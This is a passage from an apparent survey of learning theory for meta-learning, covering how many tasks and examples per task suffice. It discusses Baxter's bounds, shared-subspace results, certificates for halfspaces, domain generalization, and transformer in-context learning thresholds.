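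Tasks can also be too similar. Suppose every head consists of the same vector of length 1 plus a random perpendicular part of length 0.1. A total variance of 0.01 is then spread over the nine remaining directions, so ν is about 0.001, and the subspace takes roughly 90 times as much data to learn as in the balanced case.

How much a missing direction matters depends on the guarantee. If 1% of new tasks lie along it, and predicting zero on such a task gives a squared error of 1, missing the direction completely adds only 0.01 to the average error over the environment. A learner that misses it can still satisfy a bound on best-head error or transfer risk, but not one that must hold for every task in the subspace.

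### The price of each kind of guarantee

The shared-subspace theorems and Baxter's theorem answer the question of how many tasks suffice under very different conditions.

| | Baxter's theorem | Shared-subspace theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Independent draws from the environment | Fixed or random |
| Relation between tasks | No assumption | One k-dimensional subspace, with every direction in use |
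| Inputs and noise | Any distribution, with bounded loss | Light-tailed, varied inputs and independent noise |
| Result | Average best-head error over the environment | Error on a new task in the subspace after fitting its head |
| Sufficient number of tasks | Order W/ε², up to logarithms | Order k if each has enough data |
| More examples per task | Cannot replace missing tasks | Improve the features |

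With W = dk, the sufficient number of tasks falls from at least the order of dk to the order of k. Most of this reduction comes from assuming that the tasks share a subspace. Baxter's learner must see more tasks to rule out the possibility that features which work on every training task fail on the next one. In the shared-subspace model, the assumptions exclude this possibility once the training tasks cover the subspace.

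The learner can check part of this assumption. If k features are too few for the training tasks, the error on held-out examples of those tasks will be high. But it cannot tell from the training data whether future tasks will stay within the same subspace, because a direction that no training task uses does not affect the outputs. Baxter's theorem addresses this risk by assuming that tasks are sampled at random, which makes it unlikely that unseen kinds of task are common.

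### Nonlinear features

For nonlinear features, weight vectors in the input space no longer describe the tasks, so diversity needs a more general definition. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define it through the loss from using a wrong representation f′ in place of the true one, with the best head for each task. Let $\bar\Delta(f')$ be the average of this loss over the training tasks and $\Delta_{\max}(f')$ the largest value on any new task of interest. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every candidate f′ satisfies

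$$\Delta_{\max}(f')\le\frac{\bar\Delta(f')}{\nu}+\varepsilon.$$

A representation that works well on diverse training tasks therefore cannot fail badly on a new one. With linear heads and squared loss, this reduces to the earlier condition on the smallest eigenvalue. If ε = 0, and C(𝓕) and C(𝓖) measure the complexity of the representations and the heads, the excess error on a new task is of order

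$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)+n\,C(\mathcal G)}{nm}}+\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal G)}{m'}},$$

up to logarithms. The theorem covers deep networks with linear heads and losses other than squared error. It requires the same input distribution for all tasks and a class of representations that contains the true one. The square roots make it weaker than the linear results when errors are small, but Du and colleagues keep the faster rate for nonlinear features with squared loss and linear heads.

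Diversity is harder to guarantee when the heads are flexible. In one example from *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, the representation is a single weighted sum of the inputs, and each head can be any increasing function of limited steepness. The proof guarantees only ν ≥ 1/n, and only for new heads close to a weighted average of the training heads.

Cai and colleagues keep the linear subspace but let outputs depend on $\beta_i\cdot x$ through a nonlinear function, as in logistic regression. For Gaussian inputs, the average of yx over a task's examples points along $\beta_i$ in expectation, even if the learner does not know the function. The best rate for yes-or-no labels depends on d, n, m and ν in the same way as in linear regression.

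### Weaker forms of diversity

Du and colleagues also give a version without a lower limit on ν. It replaces the fixed number of features with a penalty on large weights, and assumes that the new task's weight vector is random with the same covariance as the training tasks' vectors. A direction that is rare in training then matters little for the new task. The bound still uses all nm examples, but it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nm}$ instead of $1/(nm)$. A similar result holds for networks with one hidden layer.

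*Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* replaces the eigenvalue condition with a sampling condition that applies to general features. For any representation and any task in the environment, a random training task must have a reasonable chance of being about as easy to learn with that representation as the given task. The number of tasks then needs to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the number of examples per task.

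A diversity condition is especially restrictive when tasks arrive in sequence, because the early tasks may not cover the subspace. *Beyond Task Diversity* (Duong, 2025) removed the condition for a sequence of linear bandits, in which the learner chooses actions and observes their rewards.

*Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the weight vectors lie exactly in the subspace. Each weight vector has variance 1 in each of the k shared directions and a smaller variance φ in each of the other d − k. The accuracy of the estimated subspace depends on the shared directions' fraction of the total variance, k/(k + φ(d − k)). With d = 1,000 and k = 10, a φ of only 0.01 reduces this fraction to about half, because there are 990 other directions.

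Datta and colleagues call φ "task diversity", so in their paper more diversity makes the subspace harder to find. The term has a separate use in work on transformers, where *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) applies it to weight vectors drawn from a mixture of several Gaussian distributions.

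## The fewest tasks and examples that can suffice

Baxter could not prove that a learner needs on the order of W tasks, and the shared-subspace theorems require fewer tasks only under extra assumptions. Later work looks for the minimum without those assumptions. It has determined how many examples per task are needed for some classes of heads. The number of tasks needed depends on what the learner has to produce.

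### Two examples per task

Suppose each task is to filter spam from one person's inbox. The representation has a single feature, the score b·x of a message x, and the head marks as spam the messages that score above that person's threshold. Suppose also that the environment is *realizable*, meaning that some b allows a perfect threshold for everyone.

One labelled message per person carries no information about b, because some threshold labels that message correctly whatever its score. Two messages count against a candidate b if one is spam, the other is not, and the spam message has the lower score. No threshold then labels both correctly, and the pair is *unfittable* under b. Aliakbarpour and colleagues proved that two examples per task are enough to learn b, given sufficiently many tasks. Their learner picks the b under which the fewest people have an unfittable pair.

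This rule works because a poor score must produce unfittable pairs. If even the best threshold errs on a fraction e of a person's messages, a random pair of those messages is unfittable with probability at least e². This bound is exact when half of all messages are spam and the score is unrelated to the labels. The best error is then 1/2, and 1/4 of pairs are unfittable, because half of all pairs contain one message of each kind and half of those are in the wrong order. So if less than 1% of pairs are unfittable under some b, the average best-head error for that b is below 0.1.

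To count the tasks, treat each person's pair as a single example whose correct label is "fittable". For a pair with different labels, the answer depends only on the sign of b·(x₁ − x₂), so choosing b amounts to learning a linear classifier through the origin, which has VC dimension d. Single-task theory, applied with a target error of ε² instead of ε, gives a sufficient number of tasks of order

$$n \sim \frac{d\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

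With d = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, this is about 230,000 people with two messages each. The learner can find a good b even though two messages are too few to set a reliable threshold for any one person. A new person must still label enough messages to set a threshold, because the guarantee covers best-head error, not transfer risk.

### Non-realizability certificates

Every data set that no threshold can fit contains a pair of examples that no threshold can fit, because some spam message scores below some legitimate one. Aliakbarpour and colleagues call such a small subset a *non-realizability certificate*. The important quantity for a class of heads is the smallest certificate size that suffices for every data set the class cannot fit.

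For halfspaces, which are linear yes-or-no heads on k features, that size is k + 2, by a theorem Paul Kirchberger published in 1903. In the plane, where k = 2, whenever no line separates two groups of points, four of the points are enough to prove it. For example, a point of one group may lie inside a triangle formed by three points of the other, or a segment between two points of one group may cross a segment between two points of the other.

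A halfspace can fit any k + 1 points in general position, whatever their labels. A learner with only k + 1 examples per task therefore cannot tell a good representation from a bad one, however many tasks it sees. For every realizable environment, a finite number of tasks is enough if each has k + 2 examples. The minimum is exactly k + 2 examples per task, regardless of the input dimension or the accuracy.

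The proof considers a representation whose best head has error e on some task, and a hypothetical data set of N examples from that task, with N of order (k/e) ln(1/e). With probability at least one half, no head fits all N examples, in which case they contain a certificate of size k + 2. The learner's k + 2 examples are a random subset of the N, so they match the certificate with probability at least $1/\binom{N}{k+2}$. A bad representation therefore produces unfittable data sets with positive probability, and with enough tasks the learner will see one.

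That rate can be tiny, and the sufficient number of tasks grows accordingly:

$$n = \big(dk^2+\ln(1/\delta)\big)\cdot O\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k+2}.$$

The factor dk² comes from the VC dimension of the fittability test, and the exponent k + 2 appears because all the examples must fall on a certificate at once. Part of the bound's size may come from the proof. For thresholds and a best error of 0.1, the general argument guarantees only that at least one pair in about 660,000 is unfittable, whereas the direct argument guarantees at least one in 100.

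### More examples, far fewer tasks

Once each task has order (k/ε) ln(1/ε) examples, the number of tasks needed is no longer exponential, and order dk² ln²(1/ε)/ε² tasks suffice. If the representation's best error on a task is above ε, it will fail to fit that task's data set at least half of the time, so the learner no longer depends on a lucky draw. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, again with constants of 1, 12 examples per task call for about 2 × 10²¹ tasks, and 230 examples per task call for about 53 million.

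Counting unfittable data sets is less useful when no representation is perfect, because every candidate representation produces some. In that case, Aliakbarpour and colleagues have the learner minimise the average training error, as Baxter did. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner needs on the order of dk²/ε⁴ tasks with k/ε² examples each. Baxter's bound on the number of tasks grows only like dk/ε² for W = dk parameters, but his covering argument requires predictions that change gradually with the parameters. The predictions of yes-or-no heads jump from one answer to the other, so his bound does not apply to them without a further assumption, such as a margin between the two classes.

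### Multi-task learning with linear features

A learner that only has to predict well on n fixed tasks faces a simpler problem, and Aliakbarpour and colleagues determined its sample complexity up to constants and logarithms. They treat the shared representation and the n heads as one large classifier, which receives the task's number along with the input. For halfspaces over k linear features, with k ≤ d, its VC dimension is

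$$
\begin{cases}
n(d+1) & \text{if } n\le k,\\
\Theta(dk+kn) & \text{if } n>k,
\end{cases}
$$

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The total number of examples, nm, has to be of this order. With nm below a quarter of the VC dimension, every learner fails on some set of tasks, even a realizable one.

With up to n = k tasks, sharing features does not reduce the number of examples needed per task, as expected from the parameter count for linear features. With more tasks, each task needs on the order of dk/n + k examples, which is Baxter's k + W/n with W = dk. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, the number of examples per task falls from 1,001 with ten tasks to on the order of 20 with a thousand.

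The formula also shows that to reach error ε on fixed tasks, the learner needs on the order of k/ε examples of each, however many tasks there are. If it only has to deliver a representation, k + 2 examples per task are enough.

### Learners that keep all their data

The learners with k + 2 examples are *proper*, meaning they output a member of the given class of representations. An *improper* learner may output any procedure for handling new tasks. Aliakbarpour and colleagues use this freedom to turn any multi-task learner into a meta-learner. Their procedure stores all n training sets. When a new task arrives with m examples, it inserts them as one set at a random place among the stored sets, runs the multi-task learner on all n + 1 sets, and returns the predictor for the new task.

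Because the tasks are i.i.d., the new one is statistically indistinguishable from the old ones. Its expected error therefore equals the average expected error over all n + 1 tasks, so a guarantee for fixed tasks gives a guarantee for new ones. This argument needs the i.i.d. assumption because the multi-task learner could do well on average but badly on a new task from a different environment.

With the VC formula, this gives on the order of d tasks with on the order of k ln(1/ε)/ε² examples each. In the running example, that is about 1,000 tasks with 2,300 examples each. The bound on transfer risk holds only with a constant probability, such as 90%. The learner also needs as many examples from the new task as from each old one, and has to refit everything each time.

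Order d is k times smaller than W = dk, so a lower bound of order W tasks cannot hold for improper learners on this problem. It might still hold for learners that must output features, the kind Baxter had in mind. Aliakbarpour and colleagues leave open whether a proper learner can match the improper one.

### Trading tasks against examples

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *On the ERM Principle in Meta-Learning*, studied how error depends on n and m together, which they call a *learning surface*. Their hypothesis space family has a finite number K of spaces, each of VC dimension at most v, and the environment is realizable. The learner follows empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which here means that it may return any space in the family that can fit every training set perfectly. They assume that it returns the worst such space. The expected best-head error is then at most of order

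$$\frac{\ln K}{n}+\frac{v\ln (m/v)+\ln K}{m}.$$

This bound is the sum of two terms, so it is small only when there are both enough tasks and enough examples. Lower bounds show that enough tasks are always necessary, but the learner can sometimes succeed with fewer examples.

Any proper learner that sees n tasks has error at least c/n in some environment, however many examples it has of each task. This holds whenever some labelled example fits more than one space and no space is redundant. In the environment used for the proof, one easy task, which several spaces solve perfectly, has probability n/(n + 1). With probability at least 37%, the learner sees only this task and has no evidence for choosing among those spaces. For any way of choosing, there is another task on which the choice does badly, and the environment gives that task the remaining probability of 1/(n + 1).

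The number of tasks must therefore grow like 1/ε. This does not answer Baxter's question, because the constant c in the proof never exceeds 1/8 and does not grow with the family. The upper bound does grow with the family. If each of W parameters takes 32 bits, ln K is about 22W, and a number of tasks of order W/ε is sufficient.

Some families need order W tasks. One such family has W yes-or-no questions and a separate hypothesis space for each possible list of answers, containing only that list. Each task consists of one randomly chosen question, repeated in every example, so extra examples of a task add no information. After W/2 tasks, the learner has not seen at least half of the questions and can only guess their answers, so its average error is at least 1/4. These spaces have no heads to adjust, however, so the example doesn't settle whether shared features with flexible heads can also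 need order W tasks.

Alon and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed per task depends on a refined certificate size, which counts only data sets that some space in the family can fit. They call it the *dual Helly number*, after a theorem about convex sets. If it is finite, that many examples per task are enough for the error to go to zero as the number of tasks grows. If it is infinite, there are arbitrarily large values of m, the number of examples per task, at which the error stays at 1/(m + 1) or more, even with unlimited tasks. A version of the number defined for each accuracy ε gives the exact m at which the limiting error drops to ε. Aliakbarpour and colleagues had shown only that small certificates are sufficient.

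A family of two hypothesis spaces illustrates the infinite case. Inputs are intervals on the line from 0 to 1. One space has a hypothesis for every point t, which answers "yes" to an interval if t lies in it. The other contains only the hypothesis that always answers "no". Suppose the line is divided into N equal intervals and every task presents them at random, all labelled "no". No t fits all N labels, because t must lie in one of the intervals, but for any N − 1 of them some t does. The space of points therefore has a best error of 1/N, but with N − 1 examples per task it fits every task's examples perfectly.

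An ERM learner may keep picking the space of points forever. A learner that prefers the "no" hypothesis whenever both spaces fit would avoid this mistake and need only one example per task. The lower bound on examples therefore applies to the worst ERM learner, unlike the lower bound on tasks, which applies to every proper learner. Alon and colleagues leave open whether a better rule could generally learn from fewer examples.

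They also show that a complete answer for infinite families is out of reach. Their example uses all finite sets of points between 0 and 1. Each set defines a hypothesis space whose members each answer "yes" at exactly one point of the set. Every space has VC dimension at most 1, yet the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute that a proper learner can meta-learn this family. The answer depends on the size of the continuum, which those axioms leave undetermined. So no simple combinatorial number like the VC dimension can determine learnability for every family.

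### One predictor for every task

In some applications the user cannot train a new head. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, consider a diagnostic model that researchers develop at a few large hospitals and that remote clinics then use unchanged. Their learner sees n random tasks, which they call domains, and outputs a single predictor h that never adapts.

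The measure of success also differs from best-head error and transfer risk. Dwork and colleagues fix an error threshold τ, such as 0.3, and require that h's error exceed it on at most a small fraction γ of all tasks. A low average error doesn't guarantee this. A predictor with an average error of 0.25 could be perfect in three quarters of hospitals and always wrong in the rest. For that average, Markov's inequality, which Baxter used to limit the number of tasks with high error, still allows an error of 0.3 or more on up to 83% of tasks.

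ERM on the pooled data can therefore pick the wrong predictor. Suppose one hypothesis has an error of 0.3 on every task, and another has an error of 0 on half of the tasks and 0.5 on the other half. ERM tends to pick the second because its average error is only 0.25. Dwork and colleagues instead choose the hypothesis with the lowest maximum error across the training tasks.

How many tasks this takes depends on a new measure, the *domain shattering dimension*. For a margin α below the threshold τ, the hypothesis space shatters a set of tasks if, for every way of dividing the set in two, some hypothesis has an error below τ − α on all tasks in one part and above τ on all tasks in the other. The dimension D is the size of the largest shattered set. It is analogous to the VC dimension, with tasks in place of inputs and "good on this task" in place of a label.

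Suppose some hypothesis stays slightly below τ − α on every task, and each training task has enough data to estimate all errors accurately. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of tasks on which the learner's predictor exceeds τ is at most of order

$$\frac{D\ln^2 n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

No algorithm can guarantee a γ below order (D + ln(1/δ))/n. The upper and lower bounds match up to a factor of ln² n, which is large in practice. With D = 10, γ = 0.05, constants of 1 and no confidence terms, the lower bound is 200 tasks and the upper bound is about 20,000. The logarithms arise because a hypothesis whose error lies between τ − α and τ counts as neither good nor bad on a task, and these gaps allow more patterns than the bound in Sauer's lemma.

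The lower bound also applies to an error threshold somewhat stricter than τ, and it may require adding a few tasks to the collection. Without them, a large D does not always make learning hard. For example, if the possible tasks use completely separate inputs and the learner knows the tasks, it can prepare the right answers for all of them before seeing any data.

D is at most of order v ln(1/α), where v is the VC dimension of the hypothesis space, and some spaces reach this bound. Threshold rules on a line, which have v = 1, show where the logarithm comes from. In a task whose labels alternate along the line, neighbouring thresholds can have errors just above and just below 0.3. Shattering D tasks takes 2^D thresholds with different patterns of success, so the labels must alternate more often as D grows, which brings the errors closer together. A margin of α therefore allows about ln(1/α)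 such tasks.

For a fixed margin, then, any space that a learner can learn on one task also allows this kind of generalisation, with a number of tasks roughly proportional to v. The number can be much smaller. Suppose each hospital can be represented by one of five typical hospitals, so that every hypothesis's error on a hospital is within α/2 of its error on the representative. Then D is at most 5, even for a very large network.

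### Limits that hold for every method

The lower bound of Alon and colleagues leaves out improper learners. Lucas and colleagues cover any method that estimates a new task's parameters, by making the tasks hard to tell apart. They consider J tasks whose parameters are all at least 2s apart, but whose data distributions are similar, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most η between any two. The learner gets m examples of each of n training tasks and m′ examples of a new one. In the worst case, its expected loss is at least

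$$\ell(s)\left(1-\frac{1+\eta\left(\frac{nm}{J-1}+m'\right)}{\log_2 J}\right),$$

where ℓ(s) is the loss for missing the true parameters by s. The proof treats estimation as a guessing game. An estimate within s of the truth would identify which of the J tasks is the new one, and Fano's inequality from information theory limits how often anyone can guess correctly from the available data.

In this bound, a training example counts for only 1/(J − 1) as much as an example from the new task. The training tasks and the new task are different members of the same list, so the training data help mostly by ruling out candidates for the new task. With J = 1,001, a thousand training examples lower the bound as much as one example from the new task.

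When the training tasks leave part of the list unseen, the lower limit that no amount of data on them can remove is

$$\ell(s)\,\frac{\log_2(J-n)-\eta m'-1}{\log_2 J}.$$

For J = 1,024, n = 512 and ηm′ = 3, this limit is half of ℓ(s).

Lucas and colleagues find that the training data required for linear regression with d parameters grows like 2^d. The shared-subspace theorems require far less data because their tasks share structure of a known form, and a diverse sample reveals all of it. Lucas and colleagues assume only that the tasks are statistically similar, and acknowledge that their bounds may be too pessimistic when tasks have more in common.

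A lower bound for a particular environment can be much closer to what a learner achieves. In *A Distribution-Dependent Analysis of Meta-Learning*, Konobeev, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári derived such bounds on transfer risk for linear regression with Gaussian noise and task parameters. A weighted form of regression that pulls each new estimate towards a learned centre has a risk within a constant factor of these bounds.

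A one-dimensional case shows what such a bound looks like. Each task is an unknown number, drawn with variance 1 around an unknown centre, and the learner sees every number once, with noise of variance 1. After n earlier tasks, the smallest expected squared error on the next number that any method can guarantee for every centre is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{2(n+1)}.$$

With no earlier tasks the error is 1, and with nine it is 0.55. More tasks help the learner estimate the centre, but they cannot bring the error below 0.5, because the learner has only one noisy observation to show how far the new number is from the centre.

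The table omits constants and, except where shown, logarithms. The realizable rows assume that some candidate is perfect on every task. The symbol e is the accuracy to which Dwork and colleagues' learner must estimate errors.

| Result | Output | What it measures | Tasks | Examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, realizable, minimal data | A representation | Best-head error ε | $dk^2(\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{k+2}$ suffice | k + 2, the exact minimum |
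| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, realizable, more data | A representation | Best-head error ε | dk²/ε² suffice | k/ε |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, no perfect representation | A representation | Best-head error within ε of the lowest possible | dk²/ε⁴ suffice | k/ε² |
| Aliakbarpour and colleagues, improper | A procedure that stores all training data | Transfer risk within ε of the lowest best-head error | d suffice | k/ε², also for the new task |
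| Alon and colleagues, realizable | One of K hypothesis spaces | Best-head error ε | 1/ε necessary, (ln K)/ε suffice | The dual Helly number if finite and tasks are unlimited; otherwise about 1/ε for the worst ERM learner |
| Dwork and colleagues | One fixed predictor | Fraction γ of tasks with error above τ | D/γ, necessary for a slightly extended set of tasks | v/e² suffice |
| Lucas and colleagues | Parameters of the new task | Worst-case loss over J similar tasks | Nearly all J necessary if m′ is small | No number makes up for unseen tasks |

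## Predicted and measured numbers of tasks

### Four hundred Japanese characters

Baxter compared his bound with a Japanese-character experiment that he and Peter Bartlett published in 1998. Although the features had several hundred thousand parameters, those trained on 400 characters could also be used to classify about 2,600 others. Baxter and Bartlett also learned a distance measure from 400 characters and kept it fixed while learning the other 2,600.

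Baxter's theorem requires a number of tasks of order W. With W = 300,000, ε = 0.1 and the optimistic constants of the earlier numerical example, that means about 89 billion characters. The collection held about 3,000, so nobody could have met the condition. The elementary calculation for a finite list of representations hardly helps, because at the same ε and 95% confidence, 400 tasks are enough to choose among only about 150 candidates.

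The experiment cannot distinguish between Baxter's two explanations, that such bounds are generally loose and that the size of the head class was neglected. A bound that holds for every representation must cover even the worst one that fits the training tasks, but the experiment tested only the one that training found.

The unseen characters can provide a guarantee for that one representation. If they are a random sample of tasks, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true average error is at most 0.024 above the average over 2,600 of them, whatever W is. The calculation requires the finished features, so a designer cannot use it to decide beforehand how many characters to collect.

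The training and test characters belong to the same script, but Baxter calls the 400 training characters a "subset" and does not say they were drawn at random. If the experimenters had started with the most common characters, the rest might have differed systematically. The theory's constant is wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions in this experiment, and a result for a single number of tasks cannot test the predicted scaling.

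### Learning from examples in the input

More recent measurements come from transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can learn a task *in context*. Given a sequence of m examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ and a new x, it predicts the missing y without changing its weights. *Pretraining* sets these weights beforehand by minimising the prediction error on many such sequences, each from one task.

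If the tasks are independent draws from an environment, pretraining is meta-learning in Baxter's sense. With its weights fixed at θ, the network maps each set of examples z to a predictor $f_\theta(z,\cdot)$, so θ defines a learning algorithm. The predictors that θ can produce from different sets of examples form a hypothesis space, and pretraining chooses among these spaces. The average loss on new tasks is the transfer risk. The network adapts to a new task by reading its examples, so no separate head needs training.

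The pretraining loss measures error on a y that the network has not yet received as input. For fixed weights, it is therefore an unbiased estimate of the transfer risk, like the held-out errors above, and needs no correction that depends only on m. If each task supplies a single sequence, pretraining is an ordinary single-task problem with n independent examples, each a whole sequence. More sequences from the same tasks add data but no new tasks from the environment.

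### A threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many tasks this takes in a simple environment, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector w of d = 8 numbers, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Inputs x are also Gaussian, and outputs are w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. They drew n vectors and pretrained a transformer on sequences of 16 examples, generating each sequence from one of those vectors. They then tested the transformer on new vectors from the same Gaussian.

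Two known methods serve as reference points. The first knows the n training vectors and assumes that the current task is one of them. It predicts with a weighted average,

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^n p_i w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\Big),$$

which gives most weight to the vectors that fit the examples best. No method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression with penalty σ², which has the lowest possible expected loss on new vectors from the Gaussian.

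With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its error gradually approached that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a sharper change when they doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task. Between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer's predictions away from ridge regression, but from 32,768 tasks on, it moved them closer. The threshold therefore lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks.

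Raventós and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested the transformer on vectors halfway between pairs of training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. With 32 training tasks, the transformer failed on these vectors, as the first method did. With 1,024 tasks, it did better than that method but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

The experiment supports the part of Baxter's theorem that says more examples per task cannot make up for too few tasks. At the threshold number of tasks, the transformer had already trained on thousands of sequences from each task. With fewer tasks, training on more sequences made it worse at new tasks because it specialised in the tasks it had trained on.

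The predicted number of tasks is far too high. The main network had 8 layers of width 128, or about 1.6 million weights by the usual count of 12 times the squared width per layer. With 32 bits per weight, ε = 0.1 and losses between 0 and 1, the finite calculation gives about 1.7 billion tasks, at least 50,000 times the measured threshold. A smaller network, with 4 layers of width 64 and about 200,000 weights, had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. The main network had eight times as many weights and needed eight times as many tasks, which is consistent with a threshold proportional to the number of weights, but widening it further left the threshold unchanged.

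The threshold also depended on the training procedure. Increasing weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, over three orders of magnitude lowered the threshold but somewhat reduced accuracy. Training the small network four times as long did not change the threshold. Above the threshold, the trained transformers had a higher loss on the training tasks than the first reference method. A learner that could represent any function and minimised training loss exactly would have arrived at that method and failed on new tasks. The transformers' success on new tasks therefore depends on which solutions gradient descent reaches, which Baxter's bound does not describe because it holds however the solution is chosen.

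Raventós and colleagues also varied the dimension d while keeping the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The threshold was roughly 16,384 tasks for d = 8, 32,768 for d = 16 and 65,536 for d = 32, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The first reference method would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially in d, because it works only when the tasks closely cover the space of possible vectors.

The test tasks, which the paper calls fundamentally new, are new vectors drawn from the same Gaussian as the training vectors, so the i.i.d. condition holds exactly. The shared-subspace theorems give no useful estimate of the number of tasks needed here, because the vectors fill all d dimensions and there are no features to discover. The network has to learn how to do regression, whereas a learner with ridge regression built in would only have to estimate the noise level.

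### Task counts for linear attention

A theorem about a much simpler network followed in the same year. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a single layer of linear attention, the operation by which transformers combine the elements of a sequence, with its nonlinear part removed. With some weights fixed at zero, the layer predicts

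$$\hat y=x^\top\Gamma\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m y_jx_j\Big),$$

where the d × d matrix Γ is all that pretraining adjusts. This amounts to one step of gradient descent on the examples, with Γ as an adjustable step size. Each of n independent tasks supplies one sequence, and stochastic gradient descent uses each sequence once.

Counting parameters suggests that n must exceed d². The theorem replaces d² with an *effective dimension*,

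$$D_{\text{eff}}=\sum_{i,j}\min\{1,\,(n_{\text{eff}}\,\gamma_0\,\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j)^2\},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{\ln n}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction i, $\tilde\lambda_j$ is the mean square of the bracketed average in direction j, and $\gamma_0$ is the initial learning rate. The sum counts the entries of Γ that training can noticeably affect. The excess error from having only n tasks, relative to the variance of the outputs, is at most of order $D_{\text{eff}}/n_{\text{eff}}$. A second term, for incomplete optimisation, also shrinks as training proceeds.

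When inputs vary equally in all directions and n is large, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is d². It is far smaller when the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next. One example has d = 100, m = 200, noise of variance 1, and input variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With 100,000 tasks and the learning rate from the theorem's worked examples, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is about 50, so the ratio is 0.006. If $D_{\text{eff}}$ were d² = 10,000 instead, the ratio would exceed 1.

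Wu and colleagues tested this case with 10 to 100,000 tasks. The error fell towards that of ridge regression as n grew, and at 100,000 tasks it hardly changed between d = 10 and d = 100. A three-layer transformer showed the same trend with n for d = 20. The theorem correctly predicts that d need not matter when the variances fall quickly, but it does not specify the constant. The test tasks came from the training distribution, but the layer still did clearly worse than ridge regression when the input contained far fewer examples than in pretraining.

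For the equal variances that Raventós and colleagues used, the theorem's task count grows like d², but their measured threshold grew roughly like d. A different calculation, for linear attention, gives linear growth. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a result by Lu and colleagues in terms of κ, the number of distinct pretraining tasks divided by d. The model can only memorise its training tasks when κ is below 1 and generalises when κ is above 1.

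The value κ = 1 agrees with the earlier argument about subspaces. Fewer than d training vectors leave some direction of the space unused, so training does not prepare the model for tasks in that direction. For d = 8 the calculation predicts a threshold of 8 tasks, while the full transformer needed at least 16,384. The calculation gets the scaling with d right, but its constant is wrong by a factor of about 2,000. A difference in architecture may explain much of this discrepancy. A multi-layer transformer, unlike a single linear layer, can identify which training vector produced a sequence, so memorising individual tasks remains an effective solution for it.

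### Training tasks that cover only part of the space

The number of distinct tasks is only one aspect of diversity. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, instead varied how much of the task space the pretraining distribution covered. Once coverage was high enough, transformers trained on linear functions switched from a specialised solution, which worked only for tasks within that distribution, to one that worked for the entire task space. Nonlinear regression problems showed similar transitions. Goddard and colleagues also mapped how coverage interacts with the number of tasks, and found that network depth and problem dimension affect the transition.

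*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites a measured threshold of this type for simulated regression tasks. The threshold is a spread of roughly 120° in the directions of the task vectors, or about 135° when the labels are noisier. Many tasks within a narrow range of directions therefore cannot substitute for a wide range.

Here the test tasks do not all come from the training distribution, so Baxter's theorem guarantees nothing about them. The shared-subspace theorems can cover such tasks because they depend on the directions in use, not on where a new task comes from. For vectors clustered around one direction, they predict that the required data grow gradually as the cluster narrows, with no threshold angle.

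*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that diverse subspaces can let a simplified model handle tasks in regions where the training distribution has zero density. Diversity can also speed up training because the model first learns what the tasks have in common and then learns their differences much faster. In experiments, the same effects appeared in transformers such as GPT-2. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* reports that the transition at κ = 1 persists when the training tasks are not spread evenly, and that the test distribution does not affect its position.

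### A theorem for linear classification

Magen and Vardi (2025), in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*, place in-context learning explicitly in Baxter's framework, with i.i.d. tasks and a shared representation. In their environment, a task is a vector μ of length R with a random direction in an unknown k-dimensional subspace. A label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

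$$x=y\mu+z,$$

where z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d directions. The two classes are thus clouds of points around μ and −μ.

The network is again a single linear attention layer, and it predicts the sign of

$$\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m y_jx_j\Big)^{\!\top} A\,x.$$

The average in brackets estimates μ, and pretraining sets the matrix A. If A projects onto the shared subspace, it removes the noise in the other d − k directions before the new input is compared with the estimate. Magen and Vardi show that gradient descent produces a matrix with properties similar to those of this projection, but whether it approaches the projection exactly is an open question.

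Their theorem says that

$$n\ \text{of order}\ \frac{dk}{R^2}$$

training tasks suffice, provided each has at least order d/R² examples. Up to logarithms, a new task whose vector has length R′ then needs on the order of k/R′⁴ examples for a small constant error. A learner without the training tasks needs order d/R′⁴. Even one that knows the subspace needs order k/R′⁴, so the trained network is close to optimal in its use of examples.

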